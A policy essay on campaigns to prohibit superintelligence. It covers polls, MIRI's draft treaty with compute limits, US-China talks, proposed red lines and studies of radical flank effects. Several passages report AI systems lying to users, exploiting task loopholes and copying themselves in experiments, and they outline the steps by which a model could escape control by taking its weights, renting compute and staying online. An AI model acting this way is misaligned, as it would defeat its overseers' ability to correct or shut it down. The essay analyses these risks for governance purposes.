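The vagueness of the one-sentence statement probably helped it attract people who agree on little else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and several evangelical leaders among the first signatories. But nobody Hardin names runs a leading AI company or the government of a major power.

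Supporters also disagree about what they are asking for. In Hardin's announcement, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a sympathetic commentary, interprets it as ruling out actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. Under that interpretation, most current AI work could probably continue, whereas the draft treaties would stop much of it.

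Polls show real but uneven support for the campaign. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent of whom wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until developers could prove it safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 30 percent who said never and 34 percent who would allow it once it was safe. (The institute also funds Transformer's publisher.) Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But the poll found that 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development, and people can reject that without wanting a prohibition.

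The public was still worried a year later. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that 68 percent of US voters supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Mousicos notes that Congress had passed no AI law by the end of October.

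Other polls suggest that many of these people would accept less than a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards, but people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others, the kind of danger narrow use norms address. Support for a ban might fall if pollsters mentioned that China would continue, as support for restraint did in Horowitz's experiments on autonomous weapons.

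### A ban with numbers in it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that building superintelligence with present methods would cause human extinction. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which shows what a prohibition might require. Its drafters say they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses.

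The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the binding limits apply to the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and have to report runs above 10²² FLOP to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which could monitor those runs and order a pause. Further training of an existing model could use no more than 10²³ FLOP.

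A second set of rules covers chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility open to inspectors. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, which makes it possible to check how the two limits fit together. Running at full speed, 16 chips would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16\times 9.9\times 10^{14}}\approx 6.3\times 10^{7}\text{ seconds}$$

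or two years, to reach the limit on new training runs. A small hidden cluster is therefore not much of a danger on that count, but it could reach the lower limit for retraining an existing model in about 73 days. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would pass the higher limit in under three hours, so an annual inspection there would be useless. Inspectors would need to watch continuously.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from MIRI's technical governance team, proposes a similar system. The United States and China would lead the coalition and start as the only members of its executive council. The book's draft instead gives all five permanent members of the UN Security Council seats on a 15-member council and lets a simple majority order a surprise inspection, so neither the United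 States nor China could veto one. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to accept an atomic authority whose punishments it could not veto, so I expect the two-power council to be easier to sell, at least to the United States and China.

Both designs would restrict far more than the systems that anyone calls superintelligent. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so training either one would have broken the limit. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones at that scale.

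The computing limit would also weaken with time, because researchers keep making training more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run at the limit four years from now would be equivalent to one using 81 times as much computing today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods. This may be the most intrusive part of the plan, since such research can be done without the large buildings and heavy electricity use that make big training runs easier to detect.

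ControlAI takes a more political route to the same goal. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed prohibiting superintelligence for 20 years, along with some abilities that might lead to it, such as AI that improves other AI at machine speed or breaks out of its environment. When the group lobbies British politicians, however, it asks them to support binding regulation of the most powerful systems, and more than 100 had done so by December 2025. Regulation is much easier to support than a ban, so backing it does not show that a politician favors prohibition.

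### Why a limit on uses may not be enough

A nuclear weapon can go unused for decades because someone has to decide to use it, and the nuclear taboo discourages that decision. Campaigners think a norm against using superintelligence would have no comparable decision to discourage, since an AI that pursued its own goals could do harm without anyone choosing to use it, perhaps while its developers were still testing it. The book's treaty draft compares a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. As with other harms that one violator can cause, restraint by nearly everyone would not be enough.

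Scher and colleagues give reasons to expect a superintelligent system to escape control. Developers don't program a modern model's behaviour directly. They train it by adjusting billions of numerical weights until it performs well, and nobody can interpret those weights well enough to tell what goals the model has or how it would act in unfamiliar situations. Current models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. If a system could outwit its developers, they might be unable to correct their first serious mistake.

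Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that governments tightly control risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They concede that bans are usually not the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but make an exception for superintelligence.

Much therefore depends on whether developers learn to control such systems before building them. If they do, the remaining dangers come from people, such as a dictator's surveillance or a terrorist's weapon, and rules about use become more valuable. If they don't, even a norm that everyone obeyed against giving AI control of nuclear weapons would not reduce the main danger. But narrow rules can also cover development. A prohibition on training models to improve themselves without supervision is far narrower than a ban on superintelligence, and it would apply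 before anyone used the model.

### The objections to a ban

No country leading AI development accepts the prohibition. In Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews. Xi talks about keeping AI under human control, but China has not endorsed a ban either. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist. They also admit that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, sacrifice useful capabilities, expose sensitive information to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think racing is worse.

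The threshold for superintelligence is hard to define. The 2025 statement describes it as significantly outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, Hardin's announcement of the statement requires only "most" tasks, and the test in the book's draft is whether the system could destroy humanity. A model could meet Hardin's definition years before the other two. Computing power is easier to measure, but limits on it cover models that are probably harmless and may miss a dangerous one trained by a clever method that needs little computing power.

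Verification is another problem. Supporters of verification rely on the fact that frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain. Governments would trace chips through sales records, electricity use, satellite images and whistleblowers, then check whether each cluster was training new models or only running existing ones. Tamper-resistant features in the chips might eventually do part of this job, but inspectors would need physical access at first.

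In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) doubt that great powers would agree. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections apply largely to regional powers, and the great powers have not submitted to anything similarly invasive. Digital weapons are also harder to inspect than bombs. Inspectors can count shells without making them less effective, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once a rival has seen it. Measuring only chip activity would expose fewer secrets than reading the code, but inspectors would also learn less.

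Emery-Xu and colleagues also raise a broader historical objection. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The cases in earlier sections fit this fairly well. Armies that gave up gas kept high explosives, and the 1963 test ban let the nuclear powers continue testing underground. The 1972 treaty against missile defences is perhaps the nearest thing to an exception, but those defences did not work very well. Emery-Xu and colleagues find strong precedent for only one multilateral approach to powerful technologies, which is to stop their spread and add norms for their use. They doubt that it would work as well for AI, and conclude that it is too soon to choose an approach.

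Supporters of a ban can argue that superintelligence has a substitute. Hardin's signatories want controllable tools that solve particular problems in medicine, energy and education, which would supply many of the benefits. But a general who expects superintelligence to decide the next war would find these tools a weaker substitute.

### Would a frightened state want a ban?

Campaigners mainly reply that a government that understood the danger would want the ban out of self-interest, just as governments avoid nuclear war without a court to stop them. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once they understand the risks. A small model helps show when this would be true.

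Suppose two countries are racing. Let *p* be the chance that the first superintelligence causes a catastrophe, whoever builds it, and *q* the chance that our country gets there first. Score winning safely as 1, losing as −1, catastrophe as −10 and a halt that both sides observe as 0. The value of racing is then

$$(1-p)(2q-1)-10p.$$

If the countries are evenly matched, *q* is one half and the first term disappears, so any risk makes the halt better. A country that thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning gets 0.6 − 10.6*p*, and prefers the halt only if it puts the risk above about 6 percent. If catastrophe is 100 times as bad as losing, that threshold falls to about 0.6 percent. The country that believes it is ahead therefore needs the most persuading, which is a problem because both superpowers have to sign.

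In this model, stopping alone is worse than racing at every level of risk short of certainty, because the other country builds the system anyway. To justify stopping, a leader therefore has to believe both that the danger is real and that the rival will stop too. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years.

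Company executives are in much the same position. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also say AI is valuable for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

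The comparison with nuclear war is also imperfect, because leaders in the 1950s knew from Hiroshima what a bomb would do to a city, while leaders today disagree about *p* itself for superintelligence. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In this model, a leader who thinks the risk is near zero and expects to win has no reason to want a ban. The reply is therefore right about a government that believes the campaigners, but it doesn't explain how they could persuade one that doesn't.

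### Red lines with a deadline

In September 2025, a month before the Statement on Superintelligence, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organizations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly. A red line is a specific AI behaviour or use that should never be allowed. The signatories wanted governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

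The organizers gave examples and left the final choice to governments. Some are familiar from earlier sections, and they have fared very differently.

| Example of a red line | Position of the United States and China, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI must not decide to launch nuclear weapons | Both affirmed human control in Lima, without enforcement |
| No lethal autonomous weapons | The United States opposes binding rules; China abstained in October's vote |
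| No AI that copies or improves itself without human authorization | No agreement |
| No AI that people cannot shut down | General remarks about human control; no joint rule |

In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had not reached the agreement and were not negotiating one. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons will report in 2028. The European Union has set some legally binding red lines, such as a ban on certain kinds of social scoring, but most leading models are built elsewhere.

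Missing a 15-month deadline is a harsh standard for calling the campaign a failure, since the partial test ban took years of talks on a much simpler subject. But the missed deadline does cast some doubt on the idea that narrow demands are easy to agree on. Both major powers have accepted, in words, only one of the four examples in the table, and they did so before the campaign began.

### What companies promised in Seoul

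Companies made a bolder promise than governments. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define in it the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

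This is formally a conditional prohibition on development, and most leading companies accepted it. But it is voluntary, and each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it.

About 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by the spring of 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's company, had only a draft by the deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the safety documentation weeks later, and a group of British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its commitments.

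The promise to stop has weakened as competition has grown. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that stopping alone would make little sense while competitors continued. One would expect both changes under the model above, in which nobody gains by halting alone.

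Some companies held back anyway. In September 2026, besides Amodei's slowdown, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company was dialling back its AI development and that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, ABC News reports. Public alarm and the companies' own fears probably mattered more than the two-year-old Seoul promises. Those promises did leave behind frameworks, thresholds and staff who test models, which could be useful to a regulator. But a company can end a voluntary slowdown whenever it likes, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is making a sacrifice or needed to pause for other reasons.

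### The incident channel

The United States and China created a dialogue on AI at their Washington summit in September 2026, along with a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz reports that some observers compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, two months before they signed the partial test ban. Such a channel can therefore be an early step toward broader agreements, though it can also be all that two rivals are able to agree on.

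Nobody has publicly explained what would count as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the two governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to share testing methods in the dialogue. If the two countries learned to test models for the same dangers in the same way, a later agreement would be much easier to write.

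Using the channel would be harder for a government than making the Lima affirmation in one respect, because it would have to admit to its main rival that one of its companies had lost control of a model. It might prefer to stay silent, especially if the warning revealed how capable the model was or invited new export controls. The hotline was easier to use, because a leader in a nuclear crisis usually wanted the other side to know what was happening. Agreeing beforehand on a short list of incidents that each side must report would reduce the temptation to stay silent, since reports would then be routine.

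According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was also reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The dialogue is a way to talk about risks without yet limiting anything.

### One word with two meanings

In 2026 the American government began using "super intelligence" in almost every statement about AI, because Trump disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and renamed it. A "super intelligence incident" in a White House document could be an ordinary chatbot helping a criminal break into a bank, so the new wording is not a victory for the people who were campaigning against superintelligence in 2023.

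The United States and China do not fully share even the term "superintelligence". The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements of their dialogue, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". At Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi discussed limits on military AI, Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

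Campaigners use "superintelligence" to mean a future system that nobody should build yet, while the White House uses it to mean a present industry that America should lead. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September. His use of the word therefore doesn't commit him to the campaigners' beliefs, and it may make their work harder. To someone who learned the word from the White House, a demand to prohibit superintelligence sounds like a demand to prohibit ChatGPT. Pollsters will have to define the term every time, as they did in the survey that Mousicos reports.

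Xi has kept the older name for the technology and talks more about control. At the Washington summit in September, he said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control", ABC News reports.

This is closer to the campaigners' concern than Trump's remark about winning, but it is not a commitment. A country that thinks it is behind also has an interest in arguing for caution. China would show it is serious if it offered to limit its own AI training or accept inspectors.

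### A red line on self-replication

Uncontrolled self-replication is a good test of whether any red line can be narrow enough for the major powers to accept and strict enough to matter. A model could copy itself onto computers its developers do not control and keep running there, so that nobody could switch off every copy. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

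Researchers at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that two freely downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had created working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials respectively. The test was fairly easy because the models started with access to their own weights. In April 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute broke the task into parts: getting hold of the weights, acquiring computing power, installing the copy and keeping it running. The best models at the time did well on many of these but struggled to pass identity checks or stay online for long, though models have improved a great deal since.

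A rule about self-replication could take at least three forms.

| Rule | What it would cost | Would the major powers accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid people to let a model spread on its own | Almost nothing | Probably |
| Make developers test for the ability, secure the weights and report escapes | Money, time and some secrecy | Perhaps |
| Forbid anyone to train or release a model with the ability | Many advanced agents and most powerful open models | Not at present |

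A ban only on models copying themselves without approval would resemble the promise about nuclear launch. No government wants a model spreading uncontrolled on its networks, so all could sign immediately, but signing would change little. Companies copy their models between their own machines every day, so the text would have to distinguish approved from unapproved copying. The ban would also punish an escape only after the copies were out, when it may be too late.

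Forbidding the ability to replicate would be strict enough to matter, but the strictness is also a problem because most of the skills a model needs to replicate are ones customers pay for, such as writing software, renting servers and fixing errors without help. The rule would also fall hardest on companies that publish their weights, since letting anyone download a model already completes the first step of replication. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek rely on open release far more than the leading American companies do, so Beijing could see the rule as an American trade weapon.

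Duties to test, secure and report look more promising. Governments could tie them to a physical feature, as regulators did when they stopped measuring oil discharges and required tankers to have separate ballast tanks. For example, they could limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights. If the weights take up a terabyte and only ten gigabytes a day can get out, stealing a full copy takes 100 days, which gives guards time to notice. An inspector could check the limit without reading the weights. The limit would not help with models whose developers publish the weights.

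The benefit would depend on how good the tests were. Suppose developers release 40 powerful models a year and one in 20 would escape if nobody checked, or two a year. Tests that catch 90 percent of the dangerous models would cut this to one escape every five years. For most technologies that would be a large improvement, but someone who believes that a single escape by a sufficiently capable system would be fatal will see only a delay. The rule would also leave companies free to build more capable models that might do harm without copying themselves.

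A natural first step would be for the two governments to agree that either side must send an alert through the incident channel when a model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control. This would give the channel its first clear trigger without requiring either country to stop training anything. Even the designers of a full prohibition disagree about whether such a step would help or hinder it. The book's treaty draft advises against smaller first steps because its drafters think the situation is already out of hand. Scher and colleagues want much the same treaty but include a plan for building up to it in stages.

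## Studies of whether radical campaigns help or harm moderate ones

People who want a ban on superintelligence often lobby the same lawmakers as people who want safety tests or a few red lines. The demand for a ban may make the milder rules easier or harder to win. Sociologists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly in movements unrelated to weapons or AI.

### Radical aims and radical tactics

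A radical flank effect occurs when a movement's most extreme wing helps or harms its moderate wing. The effect is positive if moderates gain money, support or concessions because the radicals exist, and negative if moderates lose them. Haines, the sociologist who coined the term, adds in *Radical Flank Effects* that outsiders decide who counts as radical, based on how legitimate they find a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the standard example of a moderate civil rights group, once looked radical.

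Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, point out that a group can be radical in its methods, in how much change it wants, or in its rhetoric and refusal to compromise. Most campaigners for a ban on superintelligence are radical only in how much change they want. They sign statements, draft treaties and lobby politicians, as moderates do. PauseAI, which wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful systems, holds lawful protests. StopAI, which wants a permanent ban, has also blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of its members. Much of the research concerns groups that behave more like StopAI, or far more violently, so its findings apply less well to the typical ban campaign.

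### Money and armed struggle

In a 1984 article and a later book, Haines compared what outsiders such as foundations, churches and companies gave to seven American civil rights organizations, from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). The moderates' outside income rose from 1957, and the movement's total grew sharply in the 1960s. Donations to SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality fell after 1965, as both became more militant. Haines concluded that militancy had led white donors to support the moderates instead of driving them away.

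Haines's data are poor. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of Haines's book, notes that 46 percent of the income figures are estimated or missing. The seven groups leave out the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, although Haines's argument relies on both. The moderates' income began to rise about nine years before "Black Power" became a slogan, so the movement's nonviolent successes probably explain some of the growth.

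Donations are also only a means to political change. Chenoweth and Schock cite work by Omar Wasow on thousands of American counties in the 1960s and 1970s, which found that people living near violent protests voted more Republican and those near nonviolent protests voted more Democratic. The same militancy could therefore have raised the NAACP's budget while losing it votes in Congress.

Chenoweth and Schock compared the success rates of 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Of the 48 campaigns that had an armed group fighting at the same time, 22 succeeded (46 percent), compared with 35 of the other 58 (60 percent). The gap could easily be chance, but it gives no support to the idea that armed radicals help. Campaigns with an armed group alongside them also drew about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared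 with about 100,000 for the others, although this may be because weak campaigns attract armed groups, not because armed groups weaken campaigns. Every campaign in the sample wanted radical change, so the comparison doesn't show what effect a radical aim has.

### Experiments that separate the two

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, with 2,772 people, that varied an activist group's aims and tactics independently. In the climate experiment, everyone read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its activists either held marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the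 same description of a moderate group, Global Warming Warning, and rated it.

| Climate Action Today's aim | Peaceful tactics | Damage and stone-throwing |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End all fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

The figures are average support for the moderate group. Radical tactics raised that support by about four points, roughly a seventh of a standard deviation, because the moderates looked less radical by contrast. A lawful campaign for a ban belongs in the lower left cell, where support is 1.8 points higher than in the cell above, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

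In the other experiment, on animal rights, a radical aim did hurt the group that held it. Support for the more radical group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all human consumption of animals instead of improving farm conditions. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public focuses more on what activists do than on what they say they want. If these results carry over to AI, people who demand a ban lose support and moderates gain very little.

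The positive result for tactics is not very secure either. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast more likely, and they heard no hostile politician claim that the groups were really the same. Later experiments gave less favorable results. *They're going too far* reports that a moderate climate group in Austria gained support from a radical flank only when it openly distanced itself from the radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a larger experiment on 8,001 French people, in which moderates gained nothing and extreme protests reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) covers six experiments on several movements, and in five of them extreme protest also reduced support for the cause itself.

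A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarized in Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, found that radical groups usually either raise or lower support for moderates, and are more likely to lower it when they use violence.

### Just Stop Oil and the moderates next door

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over London's orbital motorway and stopped traffic for a week. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) used the protests as a natural experiment in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. According to Social Change Lab, the research group behind the survey, YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older, more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. It tended to rise most among people whose awareness of Just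 Stop Oil had grown most.

How much of the rise was due to Just Stop Oil? Average awareness of the group rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point went with a rise of 0.09 in support for Friends of the Earth. If both figures use the same scale, the protests account for

$$0.21\times 0.09\approx 0.02$$

of a total rise of 0.06, or about a third. The UN climate conference in Egypt overlapped with the protests and could explain much of the rest. Support for climate policies did not rise with awareness of Just Stop Oil, and if anything it fell slightly, especially among people who already disliked environmental groups. So the moderates may have become a little more popular without their policies doing so.

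Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, studied Just Stop Oil's whole three-year campaign and found that its main effect was on what people discussed. Newspapers wrote more about oil and gas licences when they wrote more about the protesters. But of 250 people surveyed in 2023, only 17 could describe the group's demand, which was to stop new licences, not all oil. A Conservative minister tried to create a negative flank effect by calling the Labour Party, which also opposed new licences, the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Public support for a ban on licences did fall in 2023, mostly among Conservative voters, but Labour still won the 2024 election and support had recovered by early 2025.

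### Divestment, where only the aim was radical

The best evidence on campaigns with a radical aim and fairly ordinary tactics comes from the fossil fuel divestment campaign, which demands that universities and other investors sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. The writer Bill McKibben and his group 350.org began it in 2012. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman (2019) tested whether it changed the wider American debate. According to Vox (2017), they collected newspaper stories on climate change from 2011 to 2015, measured how coverage of McKibben, 350.org and divestment grew, and traced how the other subjects in the stories shifted.

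Divestment itself made limited progress, but ideas that had been marginal, such as a carbon tax, got more attention and respectful treatment. Hoffman says in the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* that few journalists had written about "stranded assets", meaning oil and coal reserves that companies may never be able to sell, until the divestment campaign put them in the news. Schifeling and Hoffman concede in The Conversation's *Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil fuel divestment transformed the climate debate* that the campaign's objective was largely impossible to achieve, but argue that its value lay in making room for others.

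Campaigners for a superintelligence ban hope to have roughly this effect. But the evidence is about newspaper coverage, not laws, and Congress has never passed a carbon tax. Other events between 2011 and 2015, including falling coal prices and preparations for the Paris climate agreement, would also have made reporters more interested in financial risk.

### The nuclear freeze and Reagan

The nuclear freeze movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Arms control specialists wanted much less, and mostly favoured negotiated ceilings like those in SALT II. But the campaigners pursued their demand through petitions, town meetings and ballot measures. About a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982, and that November eight of the nine states that voted on the freeze approved it.

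The moderates probably gained from the freeze movement. Ronald Reagan came to office attacking his predecessors' arms agreements, but in April 1982, as the movement grew, he told protesters against nuclear war "I'm with you", and in June his government opened talks on cutting strategic weapons. Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, recalled that the White House saw the freeze as a threat both to money for new missiles and to Reagan's re-election. Les Aspin and a few other centrist Democrats in Congress used that worry to bargain. They offered votes for the new MX missile in return for a more flexible American negotiating position, and won changes to that position. Congress later limited the MX to 50 missiles and suspended tests of anti-satellite weapons against targets in space.

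There is also evidence that the freeze campaigners lost. Reagan suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement, and in March 1983 he asked evangelical Christians to oppose it. Two weeks later he announced his plan for a missile shield, which offered frightened voters an alternative to the freeze and complicated arms talks for years. The House passed a diluted freeze resolution in May 1983 and approved money for the MX missile three weeks later, which let some members please both sides. In November the first new American missiles arrived in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on them. By the end of the year the superpowers were not negotiating on nuclear weapons.

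So the movement was at its strongest when diplomacy collapsed, and Reagan's real turn toward conciliation came later. The political scientist Beth Fischer dates it to a conciliatory speech in January 1984 and attributes it largely to Reagan's alarm at how close the superpowers had come to accidental war. Many others give more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. The 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles followed an offer Reagan made in November 1981, after huge demonstrations in Western Europe. Some of the officials behind that offer expected Moscow to refuse, which would have let them answer the protesters without giving up any missiles, but Gorbachev eventually accepted.

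The freeze movement probably got talks started sooner and helped Congress restrain some weapons, but crediting it with the treaties is much harder. This fits the studies of American antinuclear and peace protest over time that Berglund and colleagues cite, which found that protest rarely changed policy unless public opinion and political allies were already favourable. The freeze had both, with large majorities supporting it in polls. But that support dropped sharply when pollsters mentioned that the Soviet Union might come out ahead, and Walter Mondale, who endorsed the freeze, lost 49 states to Reagan in 1984.

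### The nuclear ban campaign and the moderates

In the ICAN-led campaign that produced the TPNW, the moderates are the governments and researchers who work through the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They want the test ban treaty to enter into force, an end to the production of material for bombs, and measures to reduce the risk of accidental war.

Sweden offers the clearest sign that the campaign for a nuclear ban helped more moderate efforts. In 2019, the year it decided not to sign the TPNW, it brought together 16 states without nuclear weapons, including Germany and Japan, in what became the Stockholm Initiative. The group soon published 22 modest proposals for the nuclear powers. The Swedish government was under pressure from supporters of the ban and had reason to show it was pursuing disarmament another way. The United States launched its own discussions on the conditions for disarmament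 in 2018, which looks like a similar response. In January 2022 the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The approaching review of that treaty explains the statement at least as well as the ban does, and neither the statement nor the earlier initiatives eliminated any warheads.

Examples of moderates losing support are just as easy to find. Japan sponsors a General Assembly resolution on nuclear disarmament each year, usually with very wide support. In the First Committee it received 167 votes in 2016 and 144 in 2017, after the ban treaty was adopted. Many governments objected that Japan had ignored the treaty and weakened the text to suit the nuclear powers. Japan's middle position lost support because the two sides were moving further apart and Japan had leaned towards the nuclear powers.

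The moderates also did badly by Haines's measure, income. The MacArthur Foundation, the largest private funder of work on nuclear policy, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. But its reasons concerned its own goals for nuclear materials and had little to do with ICAN, so income can be a misleading measure of a radical campaign's effect. The moderates' main proposals had stalled well before the ban campaign. The UN's disarmament conference in Geneva has negotiated no treaty since the test ban in 1996, so the campaign had little progress to interrupt. On this record, the ban seems to have neither helped nor harmed moderate work much.

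### What there is on AI

Direct evidence on AI campaigns is scarce. Researchers do not seem to have run an experiment to test whether reading about PauseAI or StopAI changes people's views of a moderate group that wants safety tests. Nor does anyone seem to have surveyed the same people before and after a blockade by AI protesters, as YouGov did for Just Stop Oil.

Events after March 2023 are at least consistent with radical campaigns helping moderate ones. That month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that about 60 percent of the public supported the pause, and lists what governments did next: Biden's executive order on AI safety in October, the first global AI safety summit in Britain in November, and new government institutes to test models. Nobody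 paused, but governments adopted these milder measures. However, ChatGPT had appeared four months before the letter and would have worried governments even without the letter.

The letter also angered people who were already working on AI's existing harms, such as biased or unaccountable systems. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that nearly all critics of the 2023 letters complained that they neglected these problems. The Carnegie Endowment similarly warned that superintelligence would crowd out other subjects. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this concern in three experiments on about 10,800 Americans and Britons, published in 2025. Reading about AI as a threat to human survival made people more worried about that threat, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This suggests that such warnings don't distract readers from existing harms, but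 the result may not apply to lawmakers, who have less time, and the participants were not judging rival campaigns.

Opponents of regulation try to make moderate rules look extreme. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic misuse and be able to shut the models down. It didn't ban any kind of AI, but critics in the industry routinely attacked it as the work of "doomers". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though his stated reason was that it covered models by size rather than by how risky their use was. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder transparency law. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, of a strategy based on "fear-mongering". A political fund backed by AI investors chose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act,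 as its first target.

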